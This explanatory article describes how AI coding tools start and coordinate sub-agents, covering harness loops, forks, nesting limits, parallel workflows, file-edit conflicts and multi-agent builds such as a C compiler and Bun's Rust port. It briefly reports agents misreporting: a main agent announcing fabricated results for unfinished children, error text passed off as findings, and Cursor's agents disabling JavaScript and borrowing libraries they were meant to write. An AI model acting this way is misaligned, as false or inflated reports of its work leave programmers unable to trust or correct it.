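# Coding tools that start sub-agents: how delegated parallel AI instances work and what risks they bring

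## What a sub-agent is and how a coding tool starts one

A sub-agent is an additional instance of a language model that an AI coding tool starts to handle part of a larger task. It works separately and returns a short text with its result. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Kimi Code (from Moonshot AI) can all do this, and a single request from a programmer may start many sub-agents. Developers disagree about how much to delegate. Some want to divide work as widely as possible, others want one agent to make all the decisions, and a third group accepts delegation only within limits enforced by ordinary software. Much of the disagreement is about what information a sub-agent starts with and what it returns. Anthropic documents both in detail for Claude Code.

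### The loop, the harness and the context window

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program on its own, so a coding tool surrounds it with ordinary software, called the harness, that does these things for it. Suppose a programmer asks why a web shop's checkout test fails about one time in ten. The harness sends the question to the model with a list of tools for reading files, searching code, running commands and editing files. The model replies with a structured request to read the test file. The harness fetches the file, adds its contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model may then request a search, then a test run, and the cycle continues until it replies without requesting a tool. A model that works in this loop is an agent, and the instance that the programmer types to is the main agent.

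Everything that passes through the loop accumulates in the context window, the limited amount of text that an instance can take into account at once. Providers measure the window in tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word, and charge by the token. Windows have become large, but long sessions can still fill them. In the release history of Claude Code, Anthropic (2026) lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a model it added on 9 November 2026. When the window fills, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing earlier material with a summary, which loses detail. Earlier material adds to the cost well before then, because the harness sends the conversation to the model again at every step. Even a test log that was needed only briefly keeps adding to the cost for the rest of the session.

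The main purpose of a sub-agent is to keep clutter out of the main conversation. In its current documentation, which covers versions up to 2.1.314, Anthropic recommends one for any side task that would fill that conversation with logs, search results or file contents that nobody will need again.

### One delegation from start to finish

The main agent starts a sub-agent by making a tool call. In Claude Code, the tool is called Agent (Task before version 2.1.63). The harness gives the main agent a list of sub-agent types with short descriptions, and the main agent chooses one by comparing the descriptions with the task. Claude Code's built-in types include Explore, which searches a codebase but has no tools for writing or editing files, Plan, which gathers material for a plan, and a general-purpose type that can both investigate and make changes. Users can add their own types, but one with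 a vague description is likely to be given the wrong tasks or none. Descriptions also take up room in the main agent's context window, and Claude Code shows a warning when those of the added types exceed 15,000 tokens in total.

If a user names a sub-agent in the request, Claude usually runs it, and picking it with the @ sign guarantees that it runs. It is less clear how readily Claude delegates without being asked. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026), an entry in a third-party release tracker, describes a new instruction of 19 July 2026 that Claude should not start agents unless the user asks for them. Anthropic's release history for that day lists only a change to two review commands, and its current documentation describes automatic delegation as normal, so the tracker's claim is weak evidence of how the tool behaves now.

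Next, the main agent writes the delegation message, which states the subtask. It does this even when the user has picked the sub-agent with the @ sign. The wording can greatly affect the sub-agent's work. For example, if the programmer mentioned earlier that the payment service is switched off on purpose this week, and the main agent leaves that out, the sub-agent may spend its whole run diagnosing the outage.

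The harness then opens a fresh context, puts the delegation message into it and starts a second loop. The main agent is now the parent, and the new instance is its child. The child starts in the parent's working directory, reads files, runs commands and chooses what to investigate next. According to Anthropic's release history, children have run in the background by default since 1 July 2026, so the parent can keep working. If a background child needs permission for something, the question appears in the user's main session.

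When the child finishes, its final text goes back to the parent as the report. The harness adds a header that marks the text as a sub-agent's output and as lacking the user's authority, in case the child has picked up planted instructions from a web page or a file. A background child's report arrives as a notification in a later turn. Until version 2.1.211, in mid-July 2026, the main agent sometimes announced results for a child that was still running, which Anthropic described in its release note as "fabricating results". Before version 2.1.199, a child that failed because of a server error could return the error text as if it were a finding.

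The child's searches, dead ends and half-read files stay in its own window, but it edits files on disk, in the directory the parent is using, unless the user or the parent has arranged for it to work in a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository. The parent's window includes only the child's own account of what it did. If the child skipped a directory and its report leaves that out, the parent can't tell from its window. The parent can still open the files or run the tests itself, but it then has to read some of the material it delegated to avoid reading.

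### What a child has at the start

A fresh child starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any conversation. This prompt is specific to the child's type and includes a few details such as the working directory. Only the main agent gets Claude Code's own long system prompt. The child also gets the project's CLAUDE.md files, in which teams write rules for their code, and a snapshot from Git, the version-control system, with the current branch and recent changes. The table follows the current documentation. Its last column covers forks, which are sub-agents that start with their parent's whole conversation.

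| At the start | Fresh child | Explore and Plan | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Its own | Their own | The parent's |
| Task message | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the conversation so far |
| Project instruction files | Yes | No | As in the parent's conversation |
| Git snapshot | Yes | No | As in the parent's conversation |
| The user's conversation | No | No | Yes |
| Files the parent has already read | No | No | Yes |

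A definition can also load skills (reusable sets of instructions) into the child at the start. A fresh child never receives the main agent's automatic memory or the writing style the user has set for replies.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a Git snapshot taken at the start of the parent's session, so a child started three hours later could get a snapshot that was missing the parent's own edits. The harness now takes the snapshot when the child starts. The Explore and Plan sub-agents don't receive the instruction files, which keeps them fast and cheap. Leaving out most rules does no harm, because the main agent still has them when it reads the report. But a rule that affects the search itself, such as leaving a certain folder alone, has to go in the delegation message.

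By default, a sub-agent that a user defines runs on the same model as the conversation that started it, so in that respect people are right to describe this as a model starting a copy of itself. The sub-agent also gets the same setting for extended thinking (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers). Before version 2.1.198, which Anthropic released on 1 July 2026, Explore always ran on Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and all sub-agents ran with extended thinking off. Explore now runs on Opus under most kinds of account when the main conversation uses the more expensive Fable. If a sub-agent's model has a smaller context window than the main conversation's, the sub-agent gets the smaller window.

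The description is wrong about everything else. The child has different standing instructions and none of the main agent's history. It receives what the main agent has learnt about the codebase and the user only if the delegation message includes it. The child is more like a contractor who has the same training as the person who hired them, but has read only the company handbook and one email.

### Forks

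A fork is nearly a copy of its parent. It starts with the parent's system prompt, tools, model and full message history, and then receives a task. But its tool calls stay out of the parent's conversation, and only the final result returns. Anthropic suggests forks for tasks where a sub-agent without that history would need too much background, and for trying several approaches from the same starting point.

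Forks are newer than ordinary sub-agents and have changed quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic still described Claude's ability to start forks on its own as experimental, but on 13 August it turned that ability on by default. Users can start a fork themselves with the command /subtask. Until 17 July that command was /fork, which now normally copies the conversation into a separate session.

A fork needs no briefing because it inherits all the text in the parent's context window, but that text takes up space in the fork's own window and may include wrong assumptions. Someone who wants a second look at a piece of code may prefer a fresh child because it has not read the author's justification for the code.

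### A definition file

Users create their own sub-agent types by writing a text file, or by having Claude write it. Here is an invented one for the failing checkout test:

```markdown
---
name: log-reader
description: Finds the cause of failures in long test or server logs. Use when a log runs to more than a few hundred lines.
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
model: sonnet
maxTurns: 30
---

Find the earliest error in the logs that the task names. Report the file,
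the line, the error text and the likeliest cause in under 200 words.
List any log you did not finish reading.
```

The block between the dashed lines holds the settings, and the text beneath becomes the child's system prompt. Only the name and description are required. The main agent matches tasks against the description, so it should state what the sub-agent does and when to use it. The tools line restricts this child to reading and searching files. Without that line, the child would inherit the main conversation's tools, except a few that the harness withholds from sub-agents. The model line selects Sonnet, which is cheaper than Opus or Fable. The last setting stops the child after 30 rounds of the loop, and the harness then marks any result it returns as partial. Other fields can give the child its own worktree, a memory that lasts between sessions, or a different permission mode.

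The final line of the prompt addresses the gap described earlier, where a child leaves something unread and the parent cannot tell. The child may not follow that instruction, but the harness enforces the tools line by never offering this child an editing tool.

A definition file in the project's .claude/agents folder is available to everyone who works on that project, and one in the user's home directory is available to that user in every project. When two files share a name, the project's version overrides the personal one, and a definition from the organisation's administrators overrides both. Claude Code ignores any field name it does not recognise and reports no error in the session. If an author misspells disallowedTools, the field for removing tools, the file still loads and the sub-agent keeps the tools the author meant to remove.

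### What delegation saves and what it costs

In the earlier checkout test, with invented numbers, the main agent's window already holds 40,000 tokens. The logs come to 120,000 tokens and the findings to 1,500. A sub-agent would also start with 8,000 tokens of prompt, instruction files and snapshot, and the delegation message takes 500.

| Invented example, in tokens | Main agent reads the logs | A child reads the logs |
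|---|---|---|
| Parent's window before | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Added to the parent's window | 121,500 | 2,000 |
| Parent's window after | 161,500 | 42,000 |
| Child's window at the end | none | 130,000 |
| New tokens in both windows | 121,500 | 132,000 |

The parent's window is about a quarter of the size it would otherwise have been, but the combined total has gone up by 10,500 tokens. The customer pays for the 120,000 tokens of logs whichever instance reads them, and now also pays for the child's starting material and for two texts that appear in both windows. Anthropic counts a child's requests toward the same usage limits as the main conversation.

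Whether delegating the logs saves money depends on how long the session continues. Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but charges only 20 cents per million for input that the model has recently processed and that is still in a cache. At those rates, the logs cost 96 cents with or without delegation, and delegating them adds about 10 cents. But it also keeps the main agent's context window smaller, which makes each of its later requests about 2.4 cents cheaper. After five more requests, the savings exceed the added cost, leaving out any surcharge for writing to the cache and the repeated sending while the logs are still coming in. If the session ends with the answer, delegating makes it about 10 cents more expensive.

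The choice of model and repeated reading can change this sum much more. Claude Sonnet 5, at its list price of $2 per million input tokens in August 2026, would read the same logs for 24 cents. A fresh child starts without the files its parent has read, so if it needs 30,000 tokens of source code to understand the logs, it reads them again, for another 24 cents at the Fable price. A fork can be cheaper here because its first request begins with exactly the same text as the parent's last one. It can therefore use the parent's cache, and 40,000 tokens of inherited conversation cost less than one cent. But the fork then carries those 40,000 tokens through every further step, which is wasteful if the task never needed them.

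### Resuming a child

Each new delegation creates an instance that starts from nothing. If the programmer reads the findings and wants to know whether the same error occurs in last week's logs, the main agent can resume the first child instead of starting a second. It does this by sending a message to the identifier that the harness returned when the first child finished. The resumed child has its full history, including tool results and earlier reasoning. The main agent cannot resume Explore and Plan, because they run once and return no identifier.

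A child treats such a message from its parent as ordinary direction, much like its original task. The message cannot replace the user's approval or change the child's permissions. If the user stopped the child by hand, the harness refuses the message and tells the parent that the user cancelled the child. Before version 2.1.304, a child that received a message right after finishing could lose its most recent work. Resuming a child depends on its transcript, the stored record of everything it read, wrote and did, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default.

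### Children that start children

A sub-agent can start its own sub-agents. Anthropic's example is a reviewer that finds several possible bugs and starts one verifier for each. The verifiers report to the reviewer, and in an interactive session only the reviewer's report goes to the main agent.

Anthropic has changed how deeply sub-agents can nest three times in under two months. Its *v2.1.172*, released on 10 June 2026, first let sub-agents start their own, up to five levels below the main conversation. In a digest of that week's changes, Anthropic (2026) said the cap was meant to prevent runaway trees of agents running at once. According to the July documentation, users could not change this limit. On 21 July Anthropic turned nesting off by default and added a setting to turn it back on. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026), an article on an IT company's developer blog,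 lists this as a breaking change. Three days later Anthropic raised the default to three levels. That is still the default in the current documentation, and users can raise it or lower it to as little as one, which rules out nesting.

Anthropic's release history gives no reason for changing the depth limit from five levels to one and then to three, but depth greatly affects the number of sub-agents. If every agent started four children, three levels would produce 84 sub-agents and five levels 1,364. Real trees are seldom so regular, and a separate cap limits how many sub-agents run at the same time. An extra level can also add cost and another summary without dividing the work, as when a sub-agent hands its entire task to another. On 7 July 2026 Anthropic reported a change that made such handoffs less likely.

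The harness enforces the limit by withholding the Agent tool from any child at the lowest permitted level, so that child has to do the work itself. A fork at that level still has the tool in its inherited list, but calling it produces an error, and no fork can start another fork at any level. Resuming a child doesn't get around the cap, because Anthropic corrected the counting so that a resumed child keeps its original depth. Each extra level adds another report between the evidence and the user. With three levels, a line in a log may be summarized three times before it reaches the main agent, and each agent along the way decides what to leave out with only its parent's account of what the programmer originally asked.

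## How tools run many sub-agents at the same time

A tool that runs several sub-agents at once needs a plan for what each one does, which jobs must wait for others and how to combine the results. Developers can write this plan before they see the task, or the main agent can make it while it works. Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code all leave the plan to the main agent, but they differ in how much the main agent must decide before the first sub-agent starts.

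### Fixed and runtime delegation

In a fixed workflow, developers decide in advance how many agents to use, what each one does and in what order they work. A workflow for fixing bugs might always use one agent to find the fault, another to write a patch and another to test it, even when the fault is a single misspelt word. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, call this static concurrency and name TRAE and OpenHands as earlier coding agents that used it. It suits work that always divides into the same steps. But developers have to foresee those divisions, which is difficult because the dependencies between parts of a program often become clear only after the work has begun.

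With runtime delegation, the main agent decides during the task whether and when to start child agents and what to give them. In the earlier checkout example, it might read the failing test, find that three services are involved and start a child for each. If it finds one wrong constant instead, it can fix that itself. The plan can fit the task more closely, but its quality depends on the model's judgement at that moment.

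Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven harnesses and found that one of them, Aider, has no sub-agents by design. OpenHands can run batches of actions in parallel. It records a conversation as a persistent log of events, from which the harness can work out the current state. OpenCode gives each available agent a set role, and delegating means choosing the role that fits the subtask.

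### Codex

In Codex, the main agent starts a child with a tool call and can then continue its own work. *Subagents*, a documentation page for a third-party Codex library, lists the tools the model can call: spawn_agent, send_input, resume_agent, wait and close_agent. The main agent might keep the main patch for itself, start one child to write tests and another to measure speed, and collect their results when it needs them.

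Each sub-agent starts with a single task assignment and has its own context. Li and colleagues inspected the code and found that each result comes back separately and that the main agent can resume work when a message arrives. The main agent doesn't need a complete plan before it starts the first sub-agent.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI changed how sub-agents in Codex CLI communicate. Previously, a child agent could communicate only with its parent. *Multi-Agent v2 in Codex CLI*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a new version, introduced across releases 0.118 to 0.120, in which agents can send messages to one another. Each agent has an address that works like a file path, such as /root/test_worker.

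It is less clear how freely Codex delegates. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* said that Codex started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked. Li and colleagues, who tested the newer version of Codex in a July configuration, describe its main agent as deciding for itself whether to start them.

OpenAI's Agents API now gives developers the same capability for their own products. *Multi-agent*, OpenAI's October 2026 documentation for the API, warns that a completed "wait" action does not mean that the sub-agent has finished its task. A main agent that assumes it does could merge an unfinished patch.

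Codex also has an experimental tool for running many similar jobs. The main agent supplies a spreadsheet file and a template such as "Review {path} owned by {owner}", and the harness starts one child per row. In June 2026, each child had 30 minutes by default and had to report exactly once. If a child stopped without reporting, Codex marked its row with an error in the results.

### Claude Code's dynamic workflows

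Claude can run ordinary sub-agents at the same time, but it has to decide at each turn what to start next, and every report goes into its context window. Thirty sub-agents that each return 1,500 tokens would add 45,000 tokens. Anthropic released an alternative called dynamic workflows in late May 2026, according to its *A harness for every task* (2026). In a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a short program that starts the sub-agents, and the harness runs it in the background.

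Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, as it stood in late October 2026, describes the functions that such a program can use. This invented example applies them to the checkout test:

```javascript
export const meta = {
  name: 'checkout-search',
  description: 'Search each service for the cause of the checkout failure',
}

const found = await agent('List the services that the checkout test calls.', {
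  schema: { type: 'object', required: ['services'],
    properties: { services: { type: 'array', items: { type: 'string' } } } },
})

const reports = await pipeline(found.services, service =>
  agent(`Look for timing faults in ${service}.`, { label: service }),
)

return await agent(
  `Rank these findings by likelihood: ${JSON.stringify(reports.filter(Boolean))}`,
)
```

The first child must finish before the others start, because the next stage uses its list. The schema requires the list to be in a fixed format, which the harness checks. The pipeline function then starts one child per service. The program waits for all of them to finish, a point called a join, and then passes their combined findings to the last child. The reports stay in the program's variables, so only the final ranking reaches the main agent's context window.

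The program can't read files or run commands, so the children have to do that. By default, up to 16 children run at once, and one run can start at most 1,000. The program also can't access the clock or random numbers, which lets the harness repeat the same sequence after an interruption and reuse the saved results of children that had finished. But it reuses results only up to the first failure. If a program started children A, B, C and D in that order and B failed, relaunching it would run C and D again even if both had succeeded.

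The main agent decides how to split the task when it writes the program, and the program then controls what runs next. The program can contain loops and conditions, but the main agent does not reconsider the plan after each report. A user can save the program and run it again later as a fixed workflow.

### Kimi Code's AgentSwarm

Kimi Code's main agent first explores the task and divides it up. It then submits a batch of sub-agents, all created from one template, each with its own assignment. The main agent waits until the whole batch has finished, then receives one report with the results in order. This is a simple way to run many similar jobs, but one slow sub-agent can delay the whole task.

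Li and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. The main agent wrote the shared code and, after 17.5 minutes, divided 22 of the tool's commands among 20 sub-agents, each with its own source files. All 20 started within 11 seconds.

But the main agent had assumed that a child could take up to two hours. Two children reported that they had finished, at 22.3 and 26.7 minutes, and the main agent kept waiting for the rest. When time ran out, 18 children were still working. Five of them had written source files, but no agent had tested the combined program, and one important command was missing. The result passed 92 of 440 tests.

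The main agent had divided the work sensibly. If it had been able to take results one at a time, it could have used the last 13 minutes to test the finished commands and write some of the missing ones.

### Comparing the three designs

The table combines the companies' documentation with code inspection and measurements by Li and colleagues. The last two rows give medians across their runs on 354 programming tasks per tool. The second-to-last row covers only runs that started a sub-agent.

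| | Codex | Claude Code workflow | Kimi Code AgentSwarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what runs next | The main agent, step by step | The program that Claude wrote | The main agent, before it submits the batch |
| What a child starts with | One task assignment | The prompt that the program passes to it | The shared template and its own assignment |
| What the child inherits | The parent's sandbox and permission choices | The session's permission rules and, by default, its model | The common template, with no difference between children except the assignment |
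| How results arrive | Separately, as messages | In the program's variables, with one final result for the main agent | Together, in one ordered report |
| What happens when a child is late | The main agent can continue, send a message or interrupt the child | The program waits at the join, and the harness restarts a child that has gone silent | The main agent waits for the whole batch |
| First child starts | 4.0% of the way through the run | 22.1% | 26.0% |
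| At least two children active | 23.9% of the run | 52.7% | 15.6% |

Codex starts sub-agents early because it can launch one before it has planned the rest, while Claude Code and Kimi Code have to prepare several assignments first. But in about a quarter of its runs, Codex started sub-agents that never overlapped with one another, so any parallel work was between the main agent and one sub-agent at a time. On the hardest tasks in LoopsBench, a benchmark of long programming projects, Claude Code started about 134 sub-agents per task and Kimi Code 67. Kimi Code had more active at its peak, 37 compared with Claude Code's 25, because it launches them in large batches while Claude Code works through successive stages.

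Li and colleagues paired each tool with its own company's model, so these differences may come from the models as well as the designs. They found mixed effects on software quality and higher token use for all three tools. The later section on whether parallel sub-agents produce better software covers these findings.

In Claude Code, the program waits for a slow sub-agent as long as it is still producing output. If the output stops for long enough, the harness restarts the sub-agent from the same prompt, up to five times. After that, a parallel stage continues with an empty result for that sub-agent, which is why the program above removes empty entries before it ranks the findings. The final ranking could leave out a whole service unless the program also checks for gaps.

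A restarted sub-agent doesn't receive the transcript of the earlier attempt, but that attempt's changes to files remain, so it may find half-finished edits with no record of who made them or why.

### When two children edit the same file

Suppose the main agent gives two children separate jobs in the web shop's code. Child A has to stop slow payments from timing out, and child B has to make failed payments try again. Both need to change this line in checkout.py:

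```python
result = charge(order, timeout=5)
```

If they share one folder, both may read the file at 10:00. At 10:04 child A saves it with this change:

```python
result = charge(order, timeout=30)
```

Child B is still working from the copy that it read at 10:00. At 10:06 it saves the whole file with its own version of the line:

```python
result = charge(order, timeout=5, retries=3)
```

Child A's change has been overwritten without an error. Child A's report still describes a 30-second timeout, which was accurate when child A wrote it. A main agent that relies on the two reports will tell the programmer that both changes are in place. An editing tool that looked for the original line would have failed to find it and warned child B, but saving the whole file doesn't include that check.

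Li and colleagues saw a similar collision while Codex was rewriting a C library in Rust. After the main agent had written and built its version, a sub-agent replaced two of the files with ones that used a different layout. This time the main agent noticed and reconciled the two versions, and the program then passed its test.

Worktrees prevent this kind of silent loss. Each child gets its own folder and its own branch, a separate line of changes in Git. Child A saves its change on one branch and child B on another, so neither can overwrite the other's file. The main agent then merges child A's branch without difficulty. When it tries to merge child B's, Git finds that both branches changed the same line and stops with a conflict:

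```text
<<<<<<< HEAD
result = charge(order, timeout=30)
=======
result = charge(order, timeout=5, retries=3)
>>>>>>> child-b
```

Both versions still exist, and the main agent or the programmer has to choose between them. The obvious choice, combining them into a 30-second timeout with three retries, makes the customer wait two minutes if all four attempts time out. Neither sub-agent had any reason to consider that delay.

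In Claude Code, the harness removes a child's worktree afterwards if the child changed nothing. According to Anthropic, in July 2026 a new worktree started by default from the repository's default branch, usually the team's shared version of the code, rather than the version the parent was working on. A child could therefore start without the parent's latest edits, even when its task was to build on them.

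In the Agents API, the main agent and its sub-agents instead share one filesystem, and agents that edit the same files must coordinate their changes, according to OpenAI's October documentation. The simplest precaution is to give each sub-agent different files, as Kimi Code did in the seqtk run, where the main agent handled the shared code itself.

Sub-agents with separate files and worktrees can still conflict in two ways. The first involves anything outside the repository. In a Claude Code run that Li and colleagues examined, two sub-agents used the same temporary folder, /tmp/t1, for their test data. One deleted and recreated the folder while it was in use by the other, which then carried on with the wrong data. Separate worktrees would not have prevented this, because the folder is shared across the whole machine.

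In the second kind, the changes merge cleanly but the combined code doesn't work. In one Kimi Code run, one child wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that checked for text such as "755". Because they were working in different files, Git would have merged their changes without reporting a conflict. Nine tests failed when the main agent first ran the combined code.

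### Agent teams

Two children can avoid some of these conflicts if they can talk to each other. Claude Code allows this through a feature called agent teams, in which a lead agent supervises several teammates. Each teammate is a full session that can run for a long time, and the team shares a task list. In the payment example, child A could tell child B about the longer timeout before either finished.

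The lead still decides what to assign next. Anthropic describes a team as a handful of agents, compared with dozens to hundreds for a workflow. The third-party *Claude orchestration guide* suggests three to five teammates and recommends giving each one its own files or a worktree. It describes the feature as experimental and off by default. Agents that message each other still need separate files, because an agent can mention a change only after identifying it as relevant to another agent.

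Teams can also override a user's setting that gives a sub-agent its own worktree. When the feature is on, a new sub-agent that Claude names normally starts as a teammate. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, this happens even if the sub-agent's definition file asks for a worktree, and the teammate then works in the main session's folder. To keep it separate, Claude has to request the worktree when it starts the sub-agent.

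### Guards against endless delegation

Claude Code limits delegation to three levels by default, so sub-agents cannot keep passing work on indefinitely. In June 2026, Codex allowed only one level by default, so a sub-agent could not start its own sub-agents. OpenAI warned that if users raised this limit, a broad instruction to delegate could lead to repeated waves of new agents.

Tools also limit how many agents can run at once. The default in Codex was six in June, and Anthropic gives a limit of 20 for ordinary sub-agents in Claude Code. If Claude tries to start another, the call fails, and the error message includes an instruction not to retry. But Claude Code doesn't limit the total over a session, so the main agent could start 20 children, wait for them to finish and start 20 more. The limit of 20 doesn't apply when the user has turned on ultracode, a setting that makes Claude plan a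 workflow for every substantial task. Workflows have a separate cap of 1,000 children per run. The harness withholds the workflow tool from every sub-agent except a fork, which keeps its parent's tools.

One research system instead requires every delegation to strictly reduce the scope of the work. An agent responsible for twelve files could pass on at most eleven and would have to do some of the work itself. Each child has less to do than its parent, so the chain must eventually end, even without a depth limit. The rule would still allow a wasteful chain from twelve files to eleven to ten, which a depth limit would stop sooner.

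It also requires a way to measure scope. That is easy when the task is a list of files, but an agent told to find a bug has no list to shorten, so the harness would have to rely on the model's own description of which part of the work it was keeping.

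## The case for dividing work among many instances

Developers who want to divide work widely first cite the limits of the context window. ODSC's *Scaling Inference Compute with Coding Agent Teams*, a November 2026 article about research by Nouha Dziri of Cohere Labs, reports that a model's attention worsens and its responses slow down once the window fills. Ten sub-agents that each read 200,000 tokens can cover two million in total, and only their reports reach the main agent.

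Supporters also argue that using more tokens usually produces a better answer. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and researchers found that the extra reasoning made it far more capable. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, from October 2026, suggests that large groups of agents are another way to use computing power to improve performance. A hundred agents can write about a hundred times as many tokens in an hour as one agent can.

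Several agents can also follow different leads at once. An agent that decides early that a slow database is making a checkout test fail may read everything afterwards with that theory in mind. Three sub-agents could investigate the database, the payment service and the test separately, and a wrong guess by one would not mislead the other two.

Finally, a fresh instance can check work without having read the author's reasons for it. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a separate reviewer because it does not inherit the assumptions and blind spots of the main conversation. The guide suggests delegating when a task involves ten or more files or at least three independent pieces of work. It advises against delegating small jobs, edits to the same file and steps that depend on one another.

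### Anthropic's research system

The founding statement of this view is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), which describes the software behind Claude's Research feature. The software uses a lead-and-workers design, in which a main agent plans the research and sub-agents do the searching. The main agent saves its plan outside its context window, which at the time held 200,000 tokens, and typically starts three to five sub-agents at once. After reading their reports, it decides whether to start more. When it has enough information, another agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

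On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a main agent running Claude Opus 4 with sub-agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

Anthropic attributed most of the advantage of using multiple agents to their greater token use. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test in which agents look for hard-to-find information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. Separate context windows let a system use more tokens on one question than a single agent can.

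In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a chat. If those ratios also held in the evaluation, the group used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent it beat. The 90.2% improvement therefore combines the effect of dividing the work with the effect of using more tokens. The figure is also relative, so it could mean a rise from 20 to 38 points out of 100 or from 50 to 95. Since the evaluation was internal, outsiders cannot check the questions or the grading.

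The models are also old, which may matter. Anthropic reported that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than giving Sonnet 3.7 twice the token budget. A question that needed several agents in 2025 may need only one with a better model. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) gives advice on when to use fewer sub-agents and how to move their work into the main agent's loop.

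In early versions of the research system, some agents started 50 sub-agents for a simple query, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, or distracted one another with constant updates. Short delegation messages caused much of the waste. When the main agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others ran the same searches on supply chains in 2025.

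Anthropic responded by adding rules to the main agent's prompt. Each delegation message had to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task. Other rules matched the effort to the question:

| Type of question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 sub-agents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 sub-agents | Divided by responsibility |

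Running sub-agents and their tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research tasks do, and that models were not yet good at coordinating with other agents in real time. Their coordination may have improved since then. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for exchanging messages. But even well-coordinated agents have to deal with the dependencies in a program. An agent that changes a shared function affects all the code that calls it, while agents researching different companies can work without affecting each other.

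### Three large builds

Three projects from 2026 are the best-known evidence that many agents can build software together. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run) that Claude wrote from scratch. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin, describes a web browser that agents built at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Jarred Sumner, describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust.

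| | C compiler | Cursor's browser | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at peak | About 64 at peak |
| Time | Two weeks | About one week for the longest run | 11 days |
| Result | 100,000 lines that can compile Linux | More than a million lines that can display some web pages | About a million added lines that pass Bun's existing tests |
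| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens | About $165,000 |
| Human role | Wrote the tests and harness and changed them when agents got stuck | Designed the harness and instructions, with no steering during a run | Planned the port, monitored it and corrected the workflows |
| Known defects | Slow output, and reliance on an existing compiler for some steps | Broken builds, JavaScript switched off, borrowed libraries | 19 known regressions, since fixed |

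Carlini's 16 agents had no main agent. Each worked in its own copy of the repository and claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. This worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so having more than one agent didn't help.

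Carlini solved this himself with GCC, an established compiler. His new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was probably in the files Claude's compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs. Most of his effort went into tests and feedback like this. The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but its programs were less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. It also called GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Simon Willison (2026) reported in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

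Cursor first tried a similar arrangement, in which equal agents claimed tasks through a shared file, but it failed. Agents kept the file locked for too long or never released it, and 20 of them got through about as much work as two or three. They also chose small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* details the design that replaced it. Planners, which write no code, divide the project into tasks and can start further planners for parts of it. Workers each complete one task in their own copy of the repository and send a report to the planner that requested it. Cursor removed an agent that merged everyone's work because it slowed down hundreds of workers.

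Cursor also stopped requiring every change to work. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. Lin says that the error rate stayed small and steady after the change, and that releasing the software would require a final pass to clean it up.

The pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026) checked the latest 100 versions of the browser's code on 16 January and found none that compiled cleanly. A week later, in an interview for Willison (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026), Lin showed the browser slowly loading Wikipedia and CNN. The agents had switched JavaScript off while they were still working on it, and had used existing libraries for parts they were supposed to write themselves. Lin said that Cursor never meant the browser for real use. Sharon Goldman (*Cursor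 used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026) reported that Cursor's chief executive had written that it "kind of works".

Bun is the strongest of the three cases because people now use the result. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June 2026, according to Sumner, and Willison (2026) found a matching version number in his own installation. Bun was also unusually easy to divide. Claude could translate its 1,448 Zig files one at a time, and the project already had a test suite with more than a million checks that did not depend on the language Bun was written in.

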